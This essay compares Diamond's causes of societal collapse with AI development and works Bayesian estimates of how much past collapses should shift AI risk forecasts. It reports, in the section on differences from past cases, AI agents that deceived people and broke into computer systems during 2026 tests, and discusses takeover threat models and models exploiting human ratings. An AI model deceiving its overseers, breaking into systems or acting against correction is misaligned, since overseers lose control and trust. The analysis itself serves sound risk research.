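Diamond's *Collapse* gives four reasons why groups make decisions that look disastrous in hindsight. They may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, perceive it but not try to solve it, or try and fail. Diamond used both ancient and modern examples. One of the modern ones is the British colonists who released rabbits in Australia without expecting them to strip the pastures.

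AI developers could fail in any of the ways on this list, since none depends on stone tools or a lack of writing. But that is little evidence that they will, because the list is general enough to cover almost any failure. The argument that pre-industrial failures carry over to AI needs more specific mechanisms and some evidence that each one is operating in AI development.

Diamond thought people often fail to anticipate a problem because they reason from a false analogy. The Norse who settled Iceland found soils that looked like Norway's and farmed them the same way, not knowing that the wind would carry off Iceland's soil far more easily. Modern experts have made similar mistakes. Admiral William Leahy, who spoke "as an expert in explosives", said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Leahy had taught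 physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. He was ignorant only of the new physics, which was unlike anything in his experience.

Some AI researchers also failed to foresee the risks of their own work. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he and his colleagues had always assumed during their careers that it would be good for these networks to become more intelligent than people. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Other people had been warning about this for decades, so the field as a whole could have foreseen the problem.

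### Change too gradual to notice

Diamond's best-known explanation for why societies fail to notice a problem is "creeping normalcy." If conditions worsen slightly on average but vary from year to year, the trend is hard to see, and each generation takes the world it grew up in as normal. In Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island, the forest shrinks slowly enough for this to happen.

This mechanism works best where change is slow and nobody keeps records, so it depends more on pre-industrial conditions than the others do. AI is changing quickly and in public. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, has become more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports that he explained this by citing hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced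 in about a month. It is hard to imagine AI researchers failing to notice change on that scale. They might still get used to alarming incidents one at a time, but there is little direct evidence for this.

People can also miss a problem because someone else has the information, as the Abbasid caliphs may have done when their farms were failing. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups complained of a similar problem with AI in a letter to US Senate leaders, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers had any real insight into what those models can do. The signatories were campaigning for stricter laws, but their point about access is hard to dispute, because outsiders can inspect an unreleased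 model only on the company's terms.

Developers can also measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded. The developers had far more data than any Norse farmer, but they still didn't see the problem until the tool was used on patients.

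So creeping normalcy carries over only weakly, but hidden information and misleading measurements carry over well.

### Private gain at shared cost

Hardin's imaginary pasture shows why people might see a problem and not try to solve it. Suppose that an extra cow earns its owner g and does damage d to the grass, which n herders share equally. The owner gains by adding the cow whenever

g > d / n

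but the group loses whenever d is greater than g. With 100 herders, a cow that earns 1 unit and does 20 units of damage costs its owner only 0.2, so the owner adds it. Nothing here depends on whether the herders can read.

Some harms from AI fit this pattern. A company that releases a model useful for fraud collects the revenue and bears little of the loss. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be different because the company's executives would die too, so private gain alone doesn't explain why a sane executive would risk it.

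The missing step is the belief that a rival will go ahead anyway. Suppose a company's work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, but if the company stopped, there would be a 90 per cent chance that a rival would add the same 2 points instead. By stopping, the company would lower the danger by only 0.2 points and lose its position in the industry. Every company can reason this way, and together they may run a risk that none would choose to run alone.

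There is good evidence of this reasoning in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Executives who ask the government to slow everyone down while their own companies continue are behaving much like a herder who wants a limit on cows but won't be the first to sell one.

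Christiano thinks poor security makes the problem worse. In the interview that Constantin describes, he said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. A company that slows down for safety gains little if an adversary can steal its methods and race ahead. In the example above, bad security raises the 90 per cent figure. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least several months.

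Commercial interests may also shape the rules that companies ask for. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill read as though the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, and that it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's opinion, and a company can sincerely prefer a narrower law. But the bill Hashim describes is what one would expect if Diamond was right about vested interests.

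Very few companies lead AI development, which gives AI an advantage over most shared pastures. Small groups with clear membership find it easier to agree on limits and catch cheats, and clear membership is among the conditions Ostrom found in lasting commons. Christiano said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. But rival governments are harder to bring into such an agreement than neighbouring farmers are.

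### Leaders who escape the harm

Diamond also argued that leaders are more likely to let a society damage itself if they can protect themselves from the results. He thought the richest Norse farmers gained little from their wealth except being the last to starve. He contrasted them with the Dutch, who maintain their dykes because rich and poor alike live below sea level. Kemp also blames elites in his theory of collapse. According to Wismayer, Kemp thinks rulers preoccupied with keeping power handled shocks badly.

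This mechanism carries over to the smaller harms from AI, but much less to extinction. Wealth protects the leaders of AI companies from job loss and widespread fake news, just as tribute protected a king from a poor harvest. It would not protect them from extinction, and in that respect they resemble the Dutch.

Sharing a danger doesn't guarantee caution, though. Kemp's example is the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945. Some physicists had raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the people in charge. Those people went ahead even though Germany had already surrendered. Kemp told Wismayer that a jury of 100 random citizens would almost certainly have refused. Nobody can test that claim. The physicists who did the calculations had concluded that ignition was practically impossible, so the decision may have been reasonable,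 but a few people made it in secret for the whole planet.

Legislators can try to make leaders bear more of the cost. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. Liability would work best for harms of moderate size, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue after one that ended human control.

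### Trying and failing

People sometimes see a problem and want to solve it but can't. According to Diamond, the solution can be beyond the group's abilities or too expensive, or the effort can come too late. The Norse could do nothing about the cooling climate, and the Easter Islanders may have had no way to keep rats away from palm seeds.

Modern science has removed many of these limits. Farmers now know how to drain a salty field, and foresters can protect seedlings. This is a strong reason to think that a pre-industrial society's failure to solve a problem is little evidence that ours would fail. But AI is a new problem, and the relevant science is young.

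Developers who train a model on human ratings reward it for answers that people rate highly, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for being helpful or honest. The model can learn to exploit the difference. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a better method in time.

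*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. It sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The institute thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent this. It thinks a technical attempt to make superintelligence safe would probably fail, and that avoiding extinction therefore depends on a political decision not to build it yet.

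### Six differences between the cases and AI

Shared causes are not enough to establish premise 4, because differences between AI and the societies covered earlier could cancel their effect. The table lists these differences and the direction in which each one points.

| Feature | Collapsed societies | Advanced AI | Effect on the chance of management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hazard | Practical experience, but little science of soils, climate or disease | Experiments, measurements and explicit warnings, with wide disagreement among experts | Raises it |
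| Speed | Decades to centuries | From about a year to several decades, depending on the forecaster | Lowers it if the fast forecasts are right |
| Geographic reach | An island, a valley or a region | Possibly the whole world | Lowers it |
| Chance to leave or recover | Many people moved, and neighbours survived | Nowhere to go, and perhaps no second attempt | Lowers it |
| Institutions | Chiefs, kings and village rules | Courts, regulators and auditors, but weak international rules | Raises it somewhat |
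| Ability to act against its makers | None for soil and trees | Possibly considerable | Lowers it |

Knowledge is modern societies' clearest advantage over pre-industrial ones. It doesn't remove the problem, partly because experts disagree so much about what they know. Nielsen also argues that if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. People are therefore least able to describe in advance the dangers peculiar to a superhuman system, and a warning without details is easy to dismiss.

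Speed matters because knowledge is useful only if people act on it in time. A society manages a hazard if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is permanent

Modern science shortens the first and third of these periods, but it does less to shorten the time people take to decide. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987, thirteen years later. That was soon enough because the layer thinned slowly. A response to AI at the same pace would come ten years too late if the damage could become permanent within three years, but would leave plenty of time if that took forty.

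People also cannot escape a global hazard by moving into new areas, a remedy that many past societies relied on. In a 1955 passage that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann wrote that people had previously absorbed the strain of rapid progress by spreading out, but could no longer do so once the effects of technology covered the whole Earth. On Diamond's account, the Maya had already met this limit on a smaller scale. The one advantage of a global problem is that the whole world can work on it, whereas Norse Greenland had at most a few thousand people and few outsiders to help them.

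Many Norse Greenlanders may have sailed to Iceland, and people who stay behind after a collapse sometimes do well. Kemp told Wismayer that in the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent. Whatever caused the improvement, Somalis could still trade with the rest of the world and receive help from it. After an AI takeover, there would be no such outside world. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Recovery from such a takeover is close to impossible by definition.

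Modern institutions are mostly a reason to doubt that pre-industrial failures carry over to AI. Regulators test medicines before doctors may prescribe them, and after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, they introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor use the crash as an example of how rules can follow a new danger. However, regulators could learn from the crash because markets survived it, and learning from accidents is much less useful against one that nobody recovers from.

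The last difference is the hardest to fit into the historical comparison. Unlike a cleared forest, an AI system might try to stop people from undoing the damage. *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* (Field and Williams, 2026) describes AI agents that deceived people and broke into computer systems during tests in 2026 without being told to. Hinton observed that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

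Some of the hazards that past societies created did fight back, but those hazards were people. The Abbasid caliphs built an army of Turkish slave soldiers to protect their rule, and in 861 some of those soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Over the next nine years, feuding factions of soldiers helped to depose or kill three more caliphs. Palace coups are therefore a better precedent than deforestation for losing control of a powerful servant. But an AI developer, unlike a caliph, can run thousands of trials on a copy of the system before deploying it. And even an obedient AI could be dangerous, as Nielsen points out, if it gave great power to a tyrant or a doomsday cult.

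Most of these differences make AI a poorer match for the old cases, but that alone is no reason to worry less about AI. A fire officer who learns that a house is full of petrol has less use for statistics on ordinary house fires, but no reason to relax. Similarly, AI's speed and global reach weaken the inference from the Maya to AI, but are reasons for concern in their own right.

Premise 4 therefore holds in a narrower form. Competition, concealed information and efforts that fall short can all cause failures with AI, as they did in pre-industrial societies. Unnoticed decline and sheltered rulers are much less likely to explain an AI catastrophe. The past cases deserve some weight, but giving them full weight would mean ignoring most of the table.

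### What slow collapses imply about fast technology

Writers who accept most of these facts still disagree about whether we can learn anything about technology from old collapses. One argument for using them is that empires usually take decades or centuries to decline, and mass extinctions take thousands of years or more, so people should be sceptical of forecasts in which humanity is lost in days or weeks. A slow decline would leave time to notice and respond.

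Critics reply that the old cases were slow because the old hazards were weak. Before 1945, no weapon could destroy a city in seconds. They add that modern societies are good at adapting to slow problems, so fast ones are the most likely to destroy us. Even if fast and slow catastrophes were equally likely, the fast ones would deserve more attention now, because people would have more time to deal with the slow ones later.

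The critics are right that the mechanism differs, because how long an empire takes to fall depends on how fast its enemies march and its soil erodes, and neither affects the speed of software. The timing argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that any catastrophe will be sudden. People could lose control of AI gradually by handing over one decision after another, and Diamond's "creeping normalcy", in which people don't notice a slow decline, would then be relevant again.

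Narayanan and Kapoor draw on earlier technologies to give a different reason to expect slow change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and spreading those products through society, and argue that each stage can only move so fast. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the main effects of AI to take decades as well, with people and organisations remaining in control.

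This view depends on their stated claim that the risks of AI come mainly from its use rather than its development. Christiano disputes this. According to Patel, he thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. Such a system could be dangerous before factories had reorganised to use it. If he is right, the forty-year delay in electrification is much better evidence of how quickly AI will make people richer than of how quickly it could become dangerous.

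By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were taking rapid progress somewhat more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure whether it can automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents, and they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Christiano's mathematical results come from tasks with checkable answers, so both he and they can point to evidence that suits their views.

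Narayanan and Kapoor's most relevant proposal for premise 4 concerns resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that making AI systems behave well is only one defence among many and that resilience is the most neglected. Historians can contribute here, even though Narayanan and Kapoor reject base rates for AI. Butzer, for example, compared old states and found that institutions often failed before the drought or invasion that finished the state. But resilience helps only with harms that leave people able to respond, so it is a much better defence against a cyberattack than against the kind of takeover Christiano describes.

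Kemp makes the strongest connection between past collapse and present danger, but he rejects Diamond's island stories as evidence. Wismayer reports that Kemp thinks writers have relied on a few emotive cases from isolated places, which are poor analogues for the modern world. Kemp instead compiled data on how long about 300 states lasted. He argues that rulers came to dominate others where resources were easy to seize and store, where a few people could monopolise weapons, and where the population couldn't easily leave. He thinks all three conditions now exist on a global scale, with data among the resources and autonomous drones among the weapons. He considers self-inflicted global collapse the most likely outcome and counts AI among the possible causes.

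Kemp's account of rulers drawn into arms races matches the competition between AI companies better than anything in the history of Easter Island does. It also highlights a danger that discussions of rogue AI can miss, that governments or companies could use AI to crush freedom. But none of the 300 states in his data faced a hazard more intelligent than its rulers, and the data record how long states lasted. As Kemp stresses, a state can end while its people carry on, so a high rate of state failure doesn't imply a high chance of human extinction.

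### Warning and response in late 2026

The optimist's best reply is that people have discussed the dangers of AI for decades. Some past societies, such as Tokugawa Japan, also had warnings, but none had as many explicit warnings about a hazard before it did its worst damage. By late 2026, there was evidence of how people were responding to the warnings about AI.

In Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. The figures are one expert's judgement, and he admitted that few people share his view that companies should pause their work on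 algorithms.

The public was uneasy too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 per cent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Unease about the pace can come from worries about jobs as easily as from fear of extinction.

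Legislation has moved more slowly than opinion. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced models before it, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues welcomed them as a sign that politicians had moved from vague concern to detailed proposals. All three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

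They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and its main weakness is delay. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Christiano's 10 per cent a year is right and stays constant, the chance of a takeover in that time would be about 15 per cent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the main effects will take decades, 18 months is a reasonable time to set up a regulator properly.

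The government and the companies have also made a voluntary agreement. On 3 December the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports January dates for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by company boards. The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had already argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for compulsory audits.

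In Diamond's terms, many people have now anticipated and perceived the problem, and some are trying to solve it. That puts AI ahead of Easter Island, where nobody is known to have tried. The attempt may still fail, but the lack of a law doesn't prove failure. By December 2026, about three and a half years had passed since prominent researchers and executives signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Three and a half years after the chemists' warning about the ozone layer, governments had no treaty either, but they later managed that hazard successfully.

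The new auditors will provide an early test of the response. A company can easily meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract. A more informative test will come the first time an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that the company is about to release, while a rival is ready to release its own.

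## How far the cases could move an estimate

A doubtful case can count as a fraction of a failure, and the fraction can be smaller when the facts are disputed or the society has little in common with AI developers. An invented example, which is not a forecast, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone lists ten hazards that modern societies created, such as cars and chlorofluorocarbons, and finds that people managed all ten.

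### What ten successes imply

The plain failure rate is 0 in 10, but few people would conclude from ten cases that failure is impossible. Statisticians avoid that conclusion by starting with a prior, which describes what someone believes about the rate before counting any cases. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff used a prior called Beta(0.5, 0.5). With this prior, f failures in n cases give an estimated failure rate of

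(f + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The prior has the same effect as one imaginary case that was half failure and half success. *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* calls such cases "virtual prior observations."

With no real cases, the estimate is 50 per cent. One managed hazard lowers it to 25 per cent, ten lower it to 4.5 per cent, and a hundred would lower it to 0.5 per cent. The prior therefore has a large effect when cases are few, but this effect becomes very small as they accumulate. After ten successes, the estimate is above zero only because the prior includes an imaginary half-failure.

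The 50 per cent starting point is an average over widely different possible failure rates, not a belief that societies fail about half the time. This prior gives a 20 per cent chance that the true failure rate is below one in ten and the same chance that it is above nine in ten. It suits someone who suspects that societies either nearly always cope or nearly always fail, but doesn't know which. Even after ten cases in which societies coped, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that the true rate is above 22 per cent.

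Freitas-Groff also calculated a 4.5 per cent chance that a category of threatening invention causes human extinction within ten years. He expected his figures of this kind to be too high, because the prior ignores other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Adding the collapses

If Easter Island, Norse Greenland and the Maya count as full failures, there are 3 failures in 13 cases. The estimate is then 3.5/14, or 25 per cent, more than five times the starting figure.

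This adds pre-industrial failures but no pre-industrial successes. Adding Tikopia, Tokugawa Japan and Iceland as managed hazards gives 3 failures in 16 cases and lowers the estimate to 20.6 per cent. It would take 21 such successes, rather than three, to lower it to 10 per cent.

The three collapses shouldn't count in full, though. A case weight is a number from 0 to 1 for how fully a case counts. Suppose that, to account for disputed facts, the weights are 0.1 for Easter Island, where a collapse before 1722 is unlikely, 0.2 for Greenland, and 0.3 for the Maya, whose kingdoms certainly fell but perhaps not through their own actions. Together, the three cases then count as 0.6 of a failure.

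That leaves 2.4 cases' worth of weight. Dropping it gives an estimate of 1.1/11.6, or 9.5 per cent. Counting it as managed hazards gives 1.1/14, or 7.9 per cent. The better choice for each case depends on what happened to the society if it did not destroy itself. If the Easter Islanders adapted to the loss of their forest, the other 0.9 of their case belongs with the managed hazards. If cold and lost trade ended Norse Greenland, its remaining weight is little evidence about self-created hazards and should be dropped. Counting Easter Island's remaining weight as a managed hazard and dropping that of the other two cases gives 8.8 per cent.

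Counting each case as a fraction of a failure is a shortcut, because each society either failed in the relevant sense or didn't. If the doubts about the three cases are independent, these weights imply a 50 per cent chance that none of them did (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Dropping the non-failures from each possible combination, working out the estimate for each, and averaging the results gives 9.2 per cent instead of 9.5, so the shortcut changes the estimate only slightly.

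### Discounting cases that are unlike AI

Even a well-documented collapse may be a poor guide to AI. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they test a drug on children after trials on adults. The adult results are relevant, but there are often so many that they would outweigh the results from children. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration therefore recommends giving the adult data less weight in many such cases.

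One common method is the power prior, which *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews along with several newer ones. It starts from the likelihood, which is how probable the old results would be at each possible failure rate. If the rate is p, the likelihood of three failures in three cases is p × p × p, or p³. The statistician raises this to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 1 the old data count in full, and at 0 they don't count at all. A power of 0.2 turns p³ into p⁰·⁶, so the three failures count as six-tenths of one failure.

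For yes-or-no outcomes, the method multiplies the historical counts by the chosen weight and adds the results to the prior, as Bennett, White and colleagues set out in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (2021). A hundred old patients at a weight of 0.3 count as thirty new ones.

Suppose the relevance weight for the pre-industrial collapses is 0.2, because some of their causes can also operate with AI but most of the circumstances differ. The 0.6 of a failure then counts as 0.12, and the estimate falls to 0.62/11.12, or 5.6 per cent.

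| Step | Failures | Total cases | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten managed hazards | 0 | 10 | 4.5% |
| Add three collapses as full failures | 3 | 13 | 25.0% |
| Also add three pre-industrial successes | 3 | 16 | 20.6% |
| Ten managed hazards, plus collapses weighted for disputed facts, with the rest dropped | 0.6 | 10.6 | 9.5% |
| The same, with the rest counted as managed | 0.6 | 13 | 7.9% |
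| Collapses weighted for facts and relevance, with the rest dropped | 0.12 | 10.12 | 5.6% |

Counting the collapses as full failures changes the estimate most, adding more than 20 percentage points. Weighting them for disputed facts removes more than 15 of those points, and weighting them for relevance removes about another 4, so the three collapses end up raising the estimate by only about 1 point. The last three rows leave out the pre-industrial successes, but adding them to the final row at the same relevance weight would lower the estimate only to 5.3 per cent.

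### Where the weights come from

The weights are judgments, and no calculation can show that 0.2 is right and 0.4 is wrong. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with much better data. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) found 12 trials that had used a fixed discount, and the researchers explained their choice of discount in only four. In one of the four, a trial of HIV treatment in children, they asked 13 experienced paediatricians.

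Newer methods discount old results more heavily the more they disagree with new ones. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) proposes a formula for the best weight, under which fully compatible old data receive no discount. These methods can't help here because nobody has yet seen how societies fare with superhuman AI, so there are no new results to compare with the old ones. People have to choose the weight by arguing about causes instead.

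The FDA also suggests that it can help to decide how to discount old results before looking at them, and it wants companies to show that they didn't pick only the favourable studies. Historians can write down their rules in advance too, but they already know the usual account of how Easter Island's story ended.

Trying other weights is a partial safeguard. Doubling all three factual weights and raising the relevance weight to 0.5 gives 9.5 per cent. Halving the factual weights and lowering the relevance weight to 0.1 gives 4.8 per cent. Moving the estimate by 10 points or more would require much higher weights than the evidence about the three societies seems to support.

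### The ten successes need weights too

The calculation so far is lopsided because it discounts the collapses twice but counts every success in full, even though a success such as the car is not much like superhuman AI either. The next table shows the estimate before and after adding the 0.12 of a failure that the collapses contribute, changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Without the collapses | With the discounted collapses |
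|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| A flat prior | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 91 successes instead of ten | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Each success counts as half a case | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| One of the ten was really a failure | 13.6% | 14.6% |

The flat prior starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) preferred it to Beta(0.5, 0.5) for judging computer classifiers, although they admitted that adding two imaginary cases is usually questionable and can matter when samples are small. They rejected a third prior, which adds no imaginary cases, because it breaks down when one of the counts is zero. The choice between the flat prior and Beta(0.5, 0.5), both defensible, moves this estimate by almost 4 points, more than the discounted collapses do.

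The 91 successes are roughly the number of threatening inventions that Freitas-Groff's ten-year figures imply if each invention is counted separately. With that many successes, both estimates fall below 1 per cent.

Counting each success as half a case raises the estimate, because it removes some of the evidence that had pulled the estimate down from its starting point of 50 per cent. Someone who thinks history offers no evidence about AI therefore can't use the 4.5 per cent estimate, since with no cases at all this prior gives 50 per cent. That 50 per cent reflects a lack of evidence and isn't a reason to expect disaster half the time.

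The discounted collapses add less than 2 points in every row, while a single genuine failure among the ten modern hazards would add about 9. Critics of the optimists would therefore do better to examine those ten hazards than to argue about Easter Island. They might well find a failure, because the definition of a managed hazard is generous.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If each of the 39 Maya centres counted as a separate failure, with the same discounts, the estimate would rise from 5.6 to about 22 per cent. But the collapses of the Maya kingdoms were connected. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.5, a standard correction would count the 39 centres as about two independent cases, and the estimate would be about 6 per cent.

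The modern successes are also connected, because a few wealthy governments with similar laws and scientific advice handled many of them. If ten successes therefore count as only five independent ones, the starting estimate rises from 4.5 to 8.3 per cent before any collapses are included.

### Failure to manage a hazard is not extinction

The 5.6 per cent is an estimate of how often societies fail to manage a hazard of their own making. It isn't the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which requires a further step:

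chance of extinction = chance of failing to manage AI × chance that such a failure causes extinction

If one failure in ten led to extinction, the 5.6 per cent would become about 0.6 per cent. If half did, it would become 2.8 per cent. The collapsed societies provide no way to choose between these figures, because none of their collapses endangered humanity as a whole.

Freitas-Groff counted a case as a failure only if it caused human extinction. Adding Easter Island, Norse Greenland and the Maya as three more cases without an extinction would therefore lower his estimate from 4.5 to 3.6 per cent. It would be absurd to find that reassuring, because local collapses like these could never have killed everyone on Earth.

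AI risk includes a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so it is at least as high as the chance of extinction from AI. We can't tell from the collapses how much higher it is. The 5.6 per cent figure has no time limit, so it isn't the risk for a given year or decade.

The 5.6 per cent figure is also for a typical hazard in the class, before considering anything that makes AI unusual. Freitas-Groff suggests starting from such a figure and asking how much each argument about AI should change the odds. Suppose someone thinks AI's speed and global reach triple the odds of failure. Odds of 5.6 to 94.4 then become 16.8 to 94.4, which raises the probability from 5.6 per cent to about 15 per cent. That one judgment changes the estimate by roughly nine times as much as all three discounted collapses do.

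### Who should change their mind after a proven failure

An average can hide the most useful thing a single collapse could show, which is that failure is possible. How much this matters depends on what someone believed beforehand. Their estimate can be split into two parts:

estimate = chance that failure is possible × failure rate if it is possible

An optimist might see only a 1 per cent chance that societies can destroy themselves, and think that, if they can, one in ten does. The optimist's estimate of the risk is then 0.1 per cent. Proof that one society destroyed itself would raise the 1 per cent to 100 per cent, and so raise the estimate a hundredfold, to 10 per cent. A pessimist who is 98 per cent sure that societies can destroy themselves, and thinks that, if they can, half do, starts at 49 per cent. The same proof would raise the pessimist's estimate to 50 per cent.

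The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the mathematics of the optimist's position in a paper published in 1932, which Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, rescued from neglect. Haldane considered someone who gives a probability k to the idea that an event never happens, and spreads the remaining belief evenly over all the possible rates. After n cases without the event, the probability that it never happens is

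(n + 1)k / (nk + 1)

Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that societies never fail, and then sees them manage ten hazards, becomes 99 per cent sure and estimates the failure rate at about 0.08 per cent. One proven failure then rules out "never", however strongly they believed it, and raises the estimate to about 15 per cent.

One of Haldane's examples was the belief that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Chemists had examined enormous numbers of hydrogen atoms without finding one in that range. At almost the same time as Haldane was writing, Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01.

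Urey had good spectroscopic evidence, whereas a disputed collapse can't rule anything out. Suppose the evidence for a collapse is ten times as likely to turn up if societies can destroy themselves as if they can't. An optimist who was 99 per cent sure that they can't should still be about 91 per cent sure after seeing it. Easter Island is too doubtful to shift the estimate even that far. Iraq under the Abbasid caliphs would be a better case to put to the optimist.

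Many optimists about AI think that modern societies, with their science and regulators, will manage the hazards of AI. They can hold that view and still accept that the Abbasids ruined Iraq, because few of them believe that societies always manage the hazards they create.
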